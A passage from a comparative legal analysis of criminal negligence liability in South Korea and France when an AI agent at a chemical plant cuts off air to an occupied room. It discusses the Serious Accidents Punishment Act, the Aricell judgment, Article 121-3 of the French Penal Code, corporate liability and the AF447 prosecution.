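*CMIT/MIT 가습기살균제 판결*, an article in a Korean environmental health journal, criticises the Supreme Court for relying on the chemical differences between the two kinds of product. It notes that people inhaled both, that both damaged the lungs, and that all the manufacturers failed to assess the danger of inhalation and concealed the ingredients. These facts strongly support the claim that each manufacturer was careless, but they support joint negligence less convincingly, because two companies can make the same mistake without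 knowing about each other.

### A developer and a deployer who never met

An AI developer and its customer usually work together more closely than rival manufacturers do. If the developer's engineers installed the agent at the plant, set its permissions together with the safety manager and saw the approval procedure, the case would resemble the Seongsu Bridge case. Both sides would have shared a project, been in contact and known that the supervisor's approval was the main protection against the agent's mistakes. A Korean court could well treat careless people on both sides as joint offenders.

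Given its warning about purchases over the internet, the Supreme Court would probably not accept joint negligence if the chemical company had instead accepted a standard licence online and the developer had never heard of the plant. Prosecutors could argue that the two still relied on each other, since the developer expected customers to supervise the agent and the company expected the developer to have tested it. But the exception in the humidifier judgment concerned similar products with a common defect, whereas an agent that misjudges rooms and an approval procedure that nobody can follow are different defects.

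This matters less than one might expect in the plant case, where the agent misjudged the room and the approval procedure then failed to catch the error. If proper care at either stage would have saved the worker, prosecutors can prove causation separately against the person responsible for that stage.

Joint negligence matters more when it is unclear whether a particular error contributed to the harm at all. Suppose three agents from different developers exchange information about a building, and one falsely reports that a room is empty. If nobody can determine which agent did so, and the developers had no contact or shared awareness, they would probably be acquitted under the humidifier judgment. The deployer who connected the three agents would be easier to convict.

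### The Serious Accidents Punishment Act

In Germany and Japan, the chief executive of a large company will often escape conviction because nobody told them about the danger. The Korean parliament made this defence much less useful when it passed the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which took effect in January 2022. The statute places duties directly on the "responsible managing officer" and punishes a breach of those duties that leads to a serious accident. It first applied to businesses with at least 50 employees and has covered those with five or more since January 2024. (Smaller building works also had a two-year reprieve.)

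For workplaces, Article 4 requires a safety and health management system with enough staff and money. Managers must also prevent accidents from recurring, carry out the authorities' orders, and ensure that the company complies with other safety laws. Under a presidential decree, the company needs, among other things, a procedure for finding and removing hazards, a budget for doing so, emergency manuals, and a check at least every six months on whether its safety managers are doing their jobs.

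One death is enough to make a workplace accident serious. So are two injuries from the same accident that each require at least six months of treatment, or three cases of certain occupational diseases from the same cause within a year. The penalties depend on the result:

| Result of a workplace accident | Responsible manager | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Death | At least 1 year in prison, a fine of up to ₩1 billion, or both | Fine of up to ₩5 billion |
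| Serious injuries or diseases | Up to 7 years in prison or a fine of up to ₩100 million | Fine of up to ₩1 billion |

A joint penalty provision makes the company liable to a fine for the manager's offence, but the company can avoid the fine by showing that it exercised proper care and supervision to prevent the offence. Article 268 of the Criminal Act has no such provision, so a company itself cannot be guilty of negligent killing.

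Under the statute, a manager is liable for a fatal accident only if the prosecution proves that the manager breached a duty and that the breach led to the death. Since the statute does not mention negligence, the general rule requiring intention should also apply to the breach. The manager must have known, or at least accepted, that the required system was missing, but need not have accepted that anyone would die.

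### Who is the responsible manager?

The Supreme Court first defined the responsible manager on 20 October 2026, in a case about a fire that killed 23 people at the lithium battery maker Aricell in June 2024. Three batteries had exploded between November 2021 and March 2022, and another exploded two days before the fire. Aricell nevertheless stacked batteries from the same production period in the work area.

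*대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court identified the responsible manager by actual power rather than job title. This manager is the person who represents and runs the whole business and has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget. A chief safety officer can take over this role only if the chief executive has delegated comparable authority over safety, including the final say on how to use the staff and money allotted to it. Even then, the chief executive remains responsible for matters that only they can decide. Aricell had no such safety officer, so its chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, was responsible.

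In December 2025 a lower court in Yeoju acquitted a chief executive because the chief safety officer was the responsible manager. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026), calls this the first judgment of its kind. After Aricell, chief executives can rely on the judgment only for decisions that the safety officer could really make alone.

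Prosecutors have also tried to hold people above the chief executive liable. After three workers died in a collapse at a quarry in Yangju, they charged the corporate group's chairman, who had received regular reports and sometimes given instructions. Another Shin & Kim newsletter reports that the court did not consider this enough, because he would have had to run the business so closely that its chief executive could hardly carry out the statutory duties. A parent company's board that orders all its subsidiaries to use AI agents would therefore not usually become responsible for safety at each of them.

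### A safety system that fits the actual danger

Aricell had written rules and a plan for assessing risks, as the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires. The Supreme Court held that these did not satisfy the newer statute, because the procedure did not specifically address the danger of lithium batteries catching fire or exploding. The company had also stopped doing the assessments in 2023.

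This is probably the most important part of the judgment for companies that use AI agents. The chemical company may have had an excellent procedure for broken fans and gas leaks before it installed the agent. If nobody revised it to cover the agent mistaking an occupied room for an empty one, a court could find that the company had no adequate procedure for that hazard.

To convict a top manager, prosecutors must usually prove that the manager's failure led people lower down to neglect their duties, and that this neglect led to the accident. In the Aricell case, the appeal court found that the company had no criteria for evaluating its safety managers, but did not hold Park responsible for this because the prosecution had not proved a connection with the fire. It did hold him responsible for the inadequate risk procedure, the missing safety budget and the lack of an emergency manual.

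In December 2024 a court in Daegu acquitted everyone accused over the death of a worker who was hit by a plastic hand tool that flew out of a moulding machine. According to an earlier Shin & Kim newsletter, this was the first acquittal for lack of a causal link between the top manager's breach of duty and the accident. A chief executive therefore cannot be convicted over missing paperwork unless proper paperwork would have made a difference.

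### Convictions, sentences and reforms

Convictions are common, but few managers go to prison. By the end of June 2026, trial courts had decided the cases of 228 defendants, including companies (장, 2026, *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*). They sentenced 107 defendants to prison but suspended 98 of those sentences. They fined 75 and acquitted 16. Of the 85 managers whose sentences were final, only three had to go to prison. The companies' fines averaged ₩98 million, about 2% of the maximum.

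Park's case ended after these figures were compiled. The trial court had sentenced Park and his son, who ran operations at Aricell, to 15 years each. The appeal court reduced the sentences to four years for Park and seven for his son, partly because it acquitted them of some charges and partly because of settlements with victims. The Supreme Court upheld these sentences and the company's fine of ₩800 million. Labour groups feared the judgment would help justify lenient punishment (최 (2026), *‘23명 참사’ 아리셀 대표 징역 4년 확정… 유족 ‘울분’*). A month later, a court in Gunsan gave the former chief executive of SeAH Besteel a suspended sentence of two years after repeated deaths at one steelworks (김 (2026), *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*).

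Sentences may become heavier. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered draft guidelines with a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident, and up to 15 years in aggravated cases. It has not set a date for adopting them. On 1 October parliament amended the Occupational Safety and Health Act to allow a surcharge of up to 5% of operating profit on companies whose safety breaches kill at least three workers within a year (김, 2026, *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*). The surcharge may worry a large company more than the current fines, but a single death like the one at the plant would not trigger it.

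In April 2024, 305 business owners also challenged the Serious Accidents Punishment Act itself in a constitutional complaint, according to 조 (2024), *제헌절 하루 앞둔 날, "중대재해처벌법 위헌 소송 '기각'이 헌법정신" 2만6천 시민 탄원*. They argued, among other things, that the Act treats firms with 5 to 49 employees like larger ones, even though the smaller firms are less able to comply. 서희원, a lawyer for a trade union federation, replied that small firms are already exempt from some requirements and can hire an outside safety service for about ₩500,000 a month.

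Critics also argue that the Act is unconstitutional because it punishes people without sufficient fault, imposes disproportionate penalties, and describes the safety duties too vaguely. 이 (2023) examines these objections in *중대재해처벌법의 위헌 여부 검토*. The vagueness objection has some force for AI agents, since a manager must decide what safety system is adequate for them before there are established standards. But the Aricell judgment at least makes clear that the manager has to consider the particular danger. The Supreme Court was still applying the Act in January 2026, when it rejected the argument in *2025도15060* (2026) that a factory had been exempt because it had fewer than 50 workers.

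### Does the Act cover software used by the public?

The Act also covers accidents that harm members of the public, such as customers and passengers. The accident must result from a defect in the design, manufacture, installation or management of a product, a public-use facility or a public transport vehicle. As with workplace accidents, one death is enough for the Act to apply, and the penalties for a fatal accident are the same.

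Software that runs on a developer's servers probably does not count as a product. The Act defines a product as "any movable property that is manufactured or processed", including property built into something else. Korean civil law limits movable property to physical things, electricity and other natural forces that people can control. Korea's civil product liability law uses much the same definition, and 김's *EU 제조물책임지침 개정안(Proposal)의 주요 내용과 시사점* explains that this law has not covered software or digital services. The ban on analogy in criminal cases makes it even harder to extend the definition to software.

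A robot is a product, however, and faulty software can make it defective. If a delivery robot kills a pedestrian because its software does not recognise people in wheelchairs, the manufacturer's top manager could be liable. But if a chatbot on a website gives someone fatal medical advice, the Act probably does not apply to its developer. This distinction is hard to defend as policy, because the robot and the chatbot could use the same model.

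The rules on facilities partly fill the gap. They cover places such as underground stations and large hospitals, and the Act expressly includes defects in how these are managed. If an agent turned off the ventilation in a crowded station, prosecutors could argue that the station's management was defective without calling the agent a product. But they would have to charge the top manager of the organisation that controls the station, and the rule would not normally cover the developer.

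### The robot at the vegetable plant

In November 2023 an industrial robot that lifted boxes of peppers killed a man at a vegetable sorting plant in Goseong. He worked for the company that had supplied the robot and was inspecting its sensor when the robot gripped him and pushed him against a conveyor belt. Police planned to investigate the people responsible for safety at the site for occupational negligence.

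News reports said the robot mistook the man for a box, but prosecutors would not have to explain that mistake to convict someone. They could ask why the robot had power while a person was within its reach. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act covered only businesses with at least 50 employees at the time, so whether it applied would have depended on the company's size.

In the same month, a Daegu court convicted one person on both kinds of charge. A worker had died while uncoiling steel that a feeder sent into a pipe production line. The company had 100 employees, and its chief executive was also in charge of safety at the factory. In *2023고단1746* (2023), the court gave the chief executive a suspended sentence of one year for occupational negligence and breaches of both safety statutes, and fined the company ₩70 million.

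### The plant case in South Korea

The safety manager would very probably be guilty under Article 268, for the same reasons as in Germany and Japan. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act is less likely to apply, because someone who runs safety at one plant seldom has the final say over the company's safety staff and budget.

The supervisor's liability is harder to decide. 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 '중처법' 무죄* (2026) reported in November 2026 that a court had convicted a team leader and a safety manager of occupational negligence after a vehicle crushed a mechanic, but had acquitted the chief executive under the Act. Having little power is therefore not enough to avoid conviction in Korea. But in the Aricell case, the appeal court acquitted an employee on the production floor because it was not his job to decide on safety measures after the earlier explosion. The plant's supervisor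 was responsible for approving requests, so the better defence is that nobody could have checked them properly in 96 seconds. If the court accepts this, the supervisor was not careless, so joint negligence does not help the prosecution.

Whether anyone at the developer's company is criminally liable again depends on the tests and on how managers responded to the report about the storeroom. But in South Korea, joint negligence could make a charge easier to prove if the developer worked closely with the plant.

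The chief executive of the chemical company faces a much greater risk of criminal liability in South Korea than in Germany or Japan. Under the Aricell test, the chief executive is probably the responsible manager. The prosecution would have to show that the company had no proper procedure for finding the agent's hazards, that the chief executive knew or accepted this, and that such a procedure would have saved the worker. The last point should be fairly easy to prove, because a competent review would have calculated how little time the supervisor had and led the company to require a check of each room. The prosecution would not have to show that the chief executive knew about the room or the 300 requests.

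The chief executive should be acquitted if the company assessed the agent specifically, reviewed the results every six months and paid for the precautions the review recommended, but the safety manager secretly dropped one. Otherwise a conviction is likely, though judging by past figures, the court would probably suspend the prison sentence.

The developer's chief executive could not be convicted under the same Act. The developer does not control the plant, so it does not owe the workplace duties there. Even if the agent were a product, the Act's rules on products would not apply, because they are part of its provisions on harm to the public, which exclude workplace accidents.

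## Why does French law ask whether a person caused the harm directly?

Since July 2000, how careless an individual must have been to be guilty under French law has depended on how directly they caused the harm. Ordinary carelessness is enough for someone who caused it directly. Someone who only created the situation in which it happened, or failed to prevent it, is guilty only if they committed a more serious kind of carelessness, called qualified fault. A court may therefore have to acquit someone whose ordinary carelessness contributed to a death. The people who build or deploy an AI agent usually contribute to harm only indirectly, so this rule could protect them where a German, Japanese or Korean court would convict.

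### How a court applies Article 121-3

After an accident, a court can work through Article 121-3 of the Penal Code as a series of questions:

1. Does the offence cover carelessness? Involuntary homicide and involuntary injury do.
2. Is it certain that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm? If not, the court acquits.
3. Did the defendant fail to take normal care for someone in their position? If not, the court acquits.
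4. Did the defendant cause the harm directly? If so, the court convicts.
5. If the defendant caused the harm only indirectly, did they commit a qualified fault? The court convicts only if they did.

A person can commit a qualified fault through a manifestly deliberate breach of a specific safety duty in a statute or regulation. Bossan explains that the rule must prescribe precise conduct and leave no room for judgement. One example is an employer who orders staff to work without helmets, harnesses or nets to save time, knowing that somebody might fall but not wanting it to happen.

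Without a deliberate breach, the prosecution must prove a serious fault (*faute caractérisée*) that exposed others to a particularly grave risk, and that the defendant could not have been unaware of this risk. The fault need not break a written rule. The risk must be one of death or permanent disability, though the actual injury may be slight. Ruet (2001), in *La responsabilité pénale pour faute d'imprudence après la loi n°2000-647*, places "could not have been unaware" somewhere between what a person should have known and what they actually knew. Courts can infer that a defendant could not have been unaware of the risk if the danger was obvious. For example, even a moderately sensible director of a children's day centre knows that a roof within easy reach of the children is dangerous.

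Ruet also notes that the article does not specify which risk the defendant could not have overlooked. If it is the particular danger, managers who never inspect anything will escape liability, because people usually discover such dangers by inspecting. If it is the general risk of not inspecting, nearly everyone will be guilty, and the reform will have achieved nothing. Ruet expects the answer to depend on the defendant's job. Failing to check creates a fairly definite risk when the job is to keep one ski resort safe, but a less definite one for a mayor, who has to prevent accidents of every kind. By the same reasoning, a court could expect more of someone who looks after a single agent than of the head of a company that sells agents for hundreds of purposes.

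### Why parliament changed the law

Until 2000, French courts convicted anyone whose carelessness was a necessary cause of an accident, however remote the connection. This worried mayors and other officials. In 1996 parliament told judges to consider a defendant's tasks, skills, authority and means, but the courts were already doing much the same, so little changed.

The law of 10 July 2000 is called the Fauchon law, after the senator who proposed it. Its drafters required grave carelessness only where a person had caused harm indirectly, as officials and managers usually do. They did not require it in every case because this would have let off careless drivers. The Senate at first wanted to punish people who caused harm indirectly only for deliberate breaches. The National Assembly added faults of "exceptional gravity", and after victims' associations protested, parliament settled on the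 lower threshold of a serious fault.

The reform also allowed civil courts to award damages for carelessness that is not criminal. Since 1912 the courts had treated criminal and civil carelessness as the same thing, so an acquittal could leave the victim without damages, and some judges convicted people of tiny faults to prevent this.

Ruet objects that distance from the harm is a poor measure of blame. Suppose a worker bumps into a colleague on a scaffold that has no guardrail, and the colleague falls. The worker caused the fall directly and the employer only indirectly, although the missing guardrail made a fall very likely. The minister of justice conceded in parliament that indirect causes are sometimes more decisive than direct ones. At a colloquium of the Sénat (2006), the law's defenders replied that it serves all citizens and not just decision-makers, because criminal liability should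 not paralyse every activity that involves some risk. This is a good argument for protecting a mayor who has two inspectors for fifty playgrounds, but it is weaker when a company has chosen to introduce a new danger.

In *Amendement n° CL45*, the politicians Delautrette, Karamanli and colleagues (2024) proposed limiting liability further, so that people who cause harm indirectly would be liable only for deliberate breaches. The amendment failed. It would have freed almost everyone who develops or deploys an AI agent from liability for carelessness, since few regulations specify precisely what they must do.

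### A wild boar and an attack dog

Parliament did not define direct causation. *La loi Fauchon du 10 juillet 2000 après plus de cinq ans* (Mayaud, 2006) discusses the case of a motorist who was driving at least 40 km/h over the limit when a wild boar ran into the road. After hitting the boar, the car hit an oncoming vehicle and killed its driver. The trial court acquitted the motorist because the boar had set off the accident. The appeal court in Nancy convicted the motorist, and the Court of Cassation upheld the conviction. It agreed that the speed was a "determining parameter" of the accident, so the motorist had caused the death directly and ordinary carelessness was enough for a conviction.

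In a 2018 case that Bossan describes, the owner of an attack dog let his young daughter hold it on a lead, without a muzzle. The dog slipped its collar and bit a passer-by in the calf. The owner committed a serious fault by leaving the dog with someone he knew might have trouble controlling it.

This may be the most useful French precedent for AI agents, because it involves something dangerous that moves by itself and a person who cannot hold it back. The plant's safety manager did something similar by leaving the agent with a supervisor who had 96 seconds for each request.

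A serious fault can also build up over time. In 2005 the court in Bonneville ruled on the 1999 Mont Blanc tunnel fire, which killed 39 people. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the court held that carelessness becomes serious when it is part of an accumulation of faults or of "prolonged ineptitude" about safety. A manager who shortens an agent's tests, ignores its first errors and then halves the number of supervisors could therefore be guilty even if no single decision was a serious fault.

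### Is everyone behind an AI agent an indirect cause?

According to Ruet, the reform protects manufacturers, importers, managers and inspectors, among others. On this view, a developer who releases a faulty agent or a deployer who gives an agent too much power has only helped to create the situation that allowed the harm.

Prosecutors could reply that the agent is merely a tool, and that a person can cause harm directly with a tool, as a motorist does when their car hits and kills someone. Lacaze, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *French Report on Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI*, conclude that French law can treat AI only as an instrument, not as a perpetrator. But as with the computer offences, the tool argument is much weaker if the defendant only set a goal and the agent picked the room. A person can also cause harm indirectly through a tool, as the manufacturer of an ordinary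 machine does.

Prosecutors could also argue that releasing or deploying the agent was the "determining parameter". Mayaud wonders whether this test implicitly removes the distinction between direct and indirect causes. But the speeding motorist hit the victim's car, so the court did not have to treat a remote decision as a direct cause. Parliament also chose its wording so that the distinction would not depend on how decisive a cause was. French courts should therefore treat most developers and deployers as indirect causes.

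The defence may go further and claim that the agent's unpredictable decision broke the causal chain, a possibility Picotti raises in *Catégories traditionnelles de droit pénal et IA*, the French version of his questionnaire. French courts require causation to be certain. In a case Mayaud describes, a motorist hit a pedestrian, who went to hospital with a broken heel and died there ten days later of an infection. The Court of Cassation overturned the motorist's conviction for involuntary homicide because the appeal court had not considered whether the infection alone had caused the death.

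In another of Mayaud's cases, an importer gave false details of a light aircraft to register it in a category that was easier to sell. Two people died when it crashed. The Paris court of appeal acquitted the importer in 2001 because it blamed the pilot's mistakes, not the false declaration. A developer who had exaggerated an agent's abilities could rely on this case if the exaggeration had nothing to do with the death. But neither case helps if the agent does its own task badly. The developer and the deployer put the agent there to make decisions such as cutting off the air, so that decision is not an outside event like an infection.

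There is no causation if the defendant only deprived the victim of a chance of survival. A developer who neglected to warn the plant about a known fault could therefore escape conviction, as in Germany.

The rule therefore mainly protects people who made an ordinary mistake. If an engineer mislabels training data and the agent misjudges rooms as a result, a German prosecutor will struggle to prove that the error caused the death. In France, even proving this would not be enough to convict the engineer. The rule gives senior people less protection, because someone who lets an untested agent control an air supply may well have committed a serious fault. It does not protect companies, which remain liable for ordinary carelessness.

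Under Article 121-3, a supervisor who clicks "approve" just before the agent cuts off the air may be the only direct cause of the harm, and so the only person a court can convict of ordinary carelessness. If the agent's requests instead take effect unless the supervisor objects, the supervisor has merely failed to prevent the harm and is an indirect cause. The supervisor's guilt might therefore depend on whether the screen has an "approve" button or a "stop" button, which should hardly matter.

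The French government does not plan to change the rule. In its answers in the European Committee on Crime Problems' *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it mentions no French judgments on crimes involving AI and calls special measures on the negligence dilemma premature. It expects the problem to be limited by the human oversight that EU law requires for high-risk systems. Oversight may well prevent accidents, but a human who has to approve each step may also become the direct cause of harm.

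Lacaze and colleagues suggest a specific mechanism for attributing harm caused by AI to people or companies. France so far has one only for automated vehicles. They also recommend that companies map the criminal risks of their AI systems in advance. The map would also help prosecutors, because a manager whose own risk map lists occupied rooms would struggle to claim ignorance of the danger.

### Endangering people without injuring them

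If the worker at the plant had noticed the bad air and walked out unharmed, nobody could be guilty of involuntary homicide or injury. Prosecutors could still consider Article 223-1, the offence of deliberately putting others at risk. It carries up to one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, according to UNJF, an online law school.

This offence requires more than a serious fault. The defendant must have broken a specific statutory or regulatory safety duty in a manifestly deliberate way, and the breach must have directly exposed someone to an immediate risk of death, mutilation or permanent disability. The Cour de cassation held in 1999 that the defendant need not have known exactly what the danger was. But an appeal court that convicted a Vinci construction company and one of its managers reasoned that the exposure must result from a voluntary act (reproduced in Cour de cassation, 2017). Someone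 who gives an agent access to the ventilation by mistake does not meet this requirement.

These conditions are hard to meet for AI. A duty to test a system adequately or supervise it appropriately is not specific enough, because it leaves room for judgement. The duty must also come from a statute or public regulation, so industry standards and a company's own safety rules do not count. Much therefore depends on whether the EU's AI Act contains duties that are precise enough. It is also hard to show that a developer directly exposed anyone to the risk if the agent became dangerous only when a customer connected it to the fans.

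Older safety rules may be more useful to prosecutors than rules about AI. The French Labour Code, for instance, requires a minimum supply of fresh air per person, such as 45 cubic metres an hour in workshops where people do light physical work. If the safety manager knew that the agent was cutting off the air to occupied rooms and let it continue, the manager could be guilty before anyone was hurt, provided the lack of air put lives in immediate danger. A manager who believed the rooms were empty did not break the rule deliberately.

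The Sénat considered a bill from its 2010–11 session that would have widened the offence in Article 223-1, making punishment depend more on how serious the fault was and less on whether it caused harm. The article still requires a deliberate breach.

### Can a manager delegate responsibility to a machine?

French courts have held the heads of businesses in regulated industries responsible for their employees' breaches since at least 1859. The head must be personally at fault, but Bossan's *La diversité des personnes responsables* describes something close to a presumption of fault once a business has broken a safety rule. In practice, the head can avoid liability only through a delegation of powers, which transfers criminal responsibility to a subordinate.

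The courts recognise a delegation only if the business is too large or too spread out for its head to supervise everything. The delegation must be unambiguous and limited to a defined area, and the head may not give the same task to several people. The subordinate must expressly accept it and have the necessary competence, authority and ability to give orders. If the delegation is valid, the subordinate is responsible in place of the head, unless the head personally took part in the offence.

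A manager cannot delegate responsibility to an AI agent in this way. The agent may be competent, and its instructions may bind employees, but it cannot accept criminal responsibility, and no court can punish it. Delegating to it would leave no one responsible. Whoever is responsible for the ventilation therefore remains responsible after installing the agent, as they would after installing a thermostat.

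The manager could make another person responsible for the agent, but a job title is not enough. The plant's supervisor can approve or reject requests, but if the supervisor cannot slow the agent down, call in a colleague or switch it off, a document making the supervisor responsible for its safety probably has no effect. Companies should also check their existing delegations. A safety manager who accepted responsibility for fans and filters years ago may lack the competence to judge an AI agent, and a court might then hold the chief executive responsible for the agent.

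### The plant case in France

The safety manager caused the harm only indirectly but probably committed a serious fault. The approval procedure exposed workers to a risk of death, and the manager must have known that it was unworkable. The manager's best defence is again that they lacked the power to change the procedure, because the court must consider the defendant's authority and means. If that defence succeeds, it also suggests that the chief executive never validly delegated responsibility for the agent.

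The supervisor faces the greatest legal risk on causation, because approving the request may count as causing the death directly. A court should still acquit, because it has to compare the supervisor with a reasonable person under the same pressure, who would probably have approved the request too. But if the request showed that somebody was in the room, ordinary carelessness would be easy to prove.

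The chief executive should be acquitted if the safety manager had a valid delegation with enough money and authority, and the chief executive did not interfere, for example by refusing to pay for a second supervisor. Without a valid delegation, a conviction is more likely than in Germany or Japan. Ruet notes that the courts assume the head of a business has the skills, power and means to ensure safety, so the test that a defendant "could not have been unaware" of the risk comes close to a duty to know of it. In an early decision under the new law, the Court of Cassation overturned the acquittal of a defendant who had not personally ensured that the business followed the rules on dangerous machines. The appeal court had found that this failure exposed others to a particularly grave risk, but had accepted that the defendant might not have known of it.

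French and German courts may reach different results for people at the developer's company. Suppose the person who approved the release had tests on occupied rooms, but a careful developer would have noticed that they included too few night shifts. A German court could convict that person if better tests would have kept the agent out of the plant. A French court should acquit, because one gap in an otherwise genuine set of tests is ordinary carelessness. It should convict if nobody had tested the agent on occupied rooms and the developer knew that customers would let it control their air supply. A manager who ignored the report about the storeroom would also be guilty of a serious fault, but the programmer who made a single mistake would not be convicted.

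## Can a company be punished when its AI agent causes harm?

The French rule on indirect harm does not protect companies. A developer whose tests included too few night shifts could therefore be guilty of involuntary homicide in France, even though the person who approved the release would probably not be. Germany, Japan and South Korea do not convict companies of negligent killing. German authorities can impose a regulatory fine, a penalty outside the criminal code, and Japanese and Korean courts can fine a company only under statutes that expressly allow it. In all four countries, prosecutors must link the company to something that people did or failed to do, so proving that its AI agent killed someone is not enough.

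### Company liability in France

Article 121-2 of the French Penal Code has made companies criminally liable since 1994. At first it applied only to offences whose legal texts mentioned companies, but since the end of 2005 it has covered almost every offence. Bossan notes an exception for offences committed through the press, broadcasting or electronic communication to the public. This exception could matter in the Paris investigation of X. Denying crimes against humanity is an offence under the press law of 1881, so prosecutors may be able to charge only individuals with it.

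The prosecution has to prove that an organ or representative of the company committed the offence on the company's behalf. Organs are the bodies and offices that run the company, such as the board and the chief executive. Representatives can bind the company in its dealings with others. Ordinary employees are neither, but an employee with a valid delegation of powers counts as a representative. If a chief executive delegates powers to a safety manager, the delegation that protects the chief executive can therefore make the company liable for the manager's carelessness.

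An offence is committed on the company's behalf if the company has an interest in it, such as saving money on safety. If an employee uses the company's AI agent to steal from customers purely for private gain, the company is not guilty.

In French law, a company is normally guilty only if its organ or representative committed the complete offence, including its mental element. French lawyers therefore call the company's guilt a "reflection" of the individual's. However, when ordinary carelessness causes harm indirectly, only the company is guilty.

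The Court of Cassation has changed its position on how precisely judges must identify the organ or representative. In a 2006 workplace accident case, it reasoned that only the company's organs or representatives could have been responsible for the safety failures, so judges did not need to name anyone. It extended this reasoning to intentional offences in 2008. From 2011 it returned to the wording of the article, and judges must now clearly attribute the offence to an organ or representative, though they can rely on any kind of evidence.

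That organ can itself be a company. Cour de cassation (2022) concerned a textile worker injured by a wadding machine. The site director had no valid delegation of powers, and the appeal court found that he had not committed a qualified fault. It still fined the operating company €20,000, because the employer had neither appointed a proper delegate nor supervised safety itself. The Cour de cassation upheld this conviction because the appeal court had identified an organ, the parent company, which was president of the operating company. It overturned the parent's own conviction, because the parent represented the subsidiary, not the reverse. A French court can thus convict a company without naming a human who was at fault.

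In France, the maximum fine for a company is five times the maximum for an individual, a rule that the Cour de cassation (2018) has described as general. For involuntary homicide, the maximum is €225,000, or €375,000 if someone broke a specific safety duty in a manifestly deliberate way. Courts can also ban the company from the activity that led to the death. A ban on supplying agents for industrial plants would hurt most developers far more than the fine.

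Since 2020, France's Court of Cassation has allowed courts, under certain conditions, to convict a company that has absorbed the offender. This is important in the AI industry, where large companies often buy small ones.

### Flight AF447

The prosecution of Airbus and Air France shows how corporate criminal liability works when automation and human error combine. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure an aircraft's speed. Without reliable readings the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at night. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift. The crew did not recognise the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

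Only the two companies were prosecuted. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It accepted that they had been imprudent but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). After a second trial between September and November 2025, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

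The Cour d'appel de Paris found four faults at Airbus:

- The cockpit display did not explain the cause of the failure. A generic message in the first few seconds would have helped the crew to react correctly, and Airbus should have added one after the first incidents in which all three probes failed.
- Airbus had not yet introduced its procedure for recovering from a stall. Experts thought the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.
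- Airbus classed the failure of the probes as "major" rather than "hazardous". As a result, the European regulator could not order corrective measures, and the aircraft stayed in service.
- Airbus was slow to tell airlines what it knew, so they did not improve their training in time.

Air France had not trained its pilots properly for this situation and had learnt too little from the repeated icing incidents its crews reported in 2008 and 2009.

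The court held that each of these faults had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. Because the defendants were companies, ordinary negligence was enough for criminal liability. The court rejected the argument that the pilots' mistakes had broken the causal chain. The companies were at fault for not preparing the pilots for this emergency, so it would have been odd to let them use the pilots' poor handling of it as a defence.

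In the plant case, the developer resembles Airbus, the chemical company resembles Air France and the supervisor resembles the pilots. If the supervisor must approve a change on a screen that does not show the basis for the agent's prediction that the room is empty, the developer has made much the same mistake as Airbus did with its display. If the chemical company collects reports of wrong predictions and does nothing with them, it repeats Air France's mistake. The autopilot switched itself off before a pilot made the fatal error, whereas the plant's agent made the error in this case. This should make it harder for the companies to blame the supervisor.

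The judgment is not final. Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation and pointed out that the prosecutors at the first trial had not supported a conviction either (*AF447 Flight*, 2026). Causation is the obvious weak point, because two courts considering the same accident disagreed about whether better information and training would have saved the aircraft. Judges will face the same problem whenever they must decide what an AI agent's supervisor would have done with a better screen.

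A French court has since convicted another airline after an accident of this kind. On 28 September 2026 the Paris criminal court fined the Spanish company Swiftair €225,000, again the maximum, for involuntary homicide, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). The aircraft, which Air Algérie had chartered from Swiftair, crashed in the Sahel in July 2014 with 116 people on board. Investigators found that ice on the engine sensors had produced false readings, so the automatic throttle kept the thrust too low, and the crew did not correct it in time.

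These fines are tiny for a large company. Airbus had revenue of €69.2 billion in 2024, so it takes in €225,000 in less than two minutes. The conviction and the findings about what the company did wrong probably matter more than the fine to Airbus and to the victims' families.

### Joint penalty provisions in Japan and South Korea

Japan's Penal Code and South Korea's Criminal Act contain no joint penalty provisions, under which a company is fined along with the employee who broke the statute. Nobody could therefore charge JR West or TEPCO with negligent killing in Japan. However, such provisions are common in both countries' laws on workplace safety, pollution, tax and financial markets.

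Under a typical clause, the prosecution must show that a representative, agent, employee or other worker committed one of the offences listed in the statute, and that the offence was connected with the company's business. Unlike in France, the offender can hold any position, however junior. This leaves the question of why the company should be punished for that person's offence.

Japan's Supreme Court held in 1957 that when an employee commits an offence, the law presumes that the employer failed to take the care needed to prevent it, for instance in choosing and supervising the employee. The employer can avoid the fine by proving that it did take that care. In 1965 the court confirmed that this also applies to companies. In theory, the company is therefore punished for its own negligence, but the presumption is difficult to rebut in practice, and a general instruction to obey the law is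 not enough.

Many Korean statutes used to punish employers for their employees' offences even when the employers had done nothing wrong. In one case, an employee had practised dentistry without a licence, and the business owner faced the same penalty as the employee, at least two years in prison. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down this provision on 29 November 2007 because the state may not punish people who are not to blame. The court applied the same reasoning to companies in 2009. Parliament then amended hundreds of statutes to exempt employers that had exercised proper care and supervision. To decide whether an employer did so, Korean courts consider factors such as the size of the business, how far it could realistically supervise the employee, and what it had done to prevent the offence.

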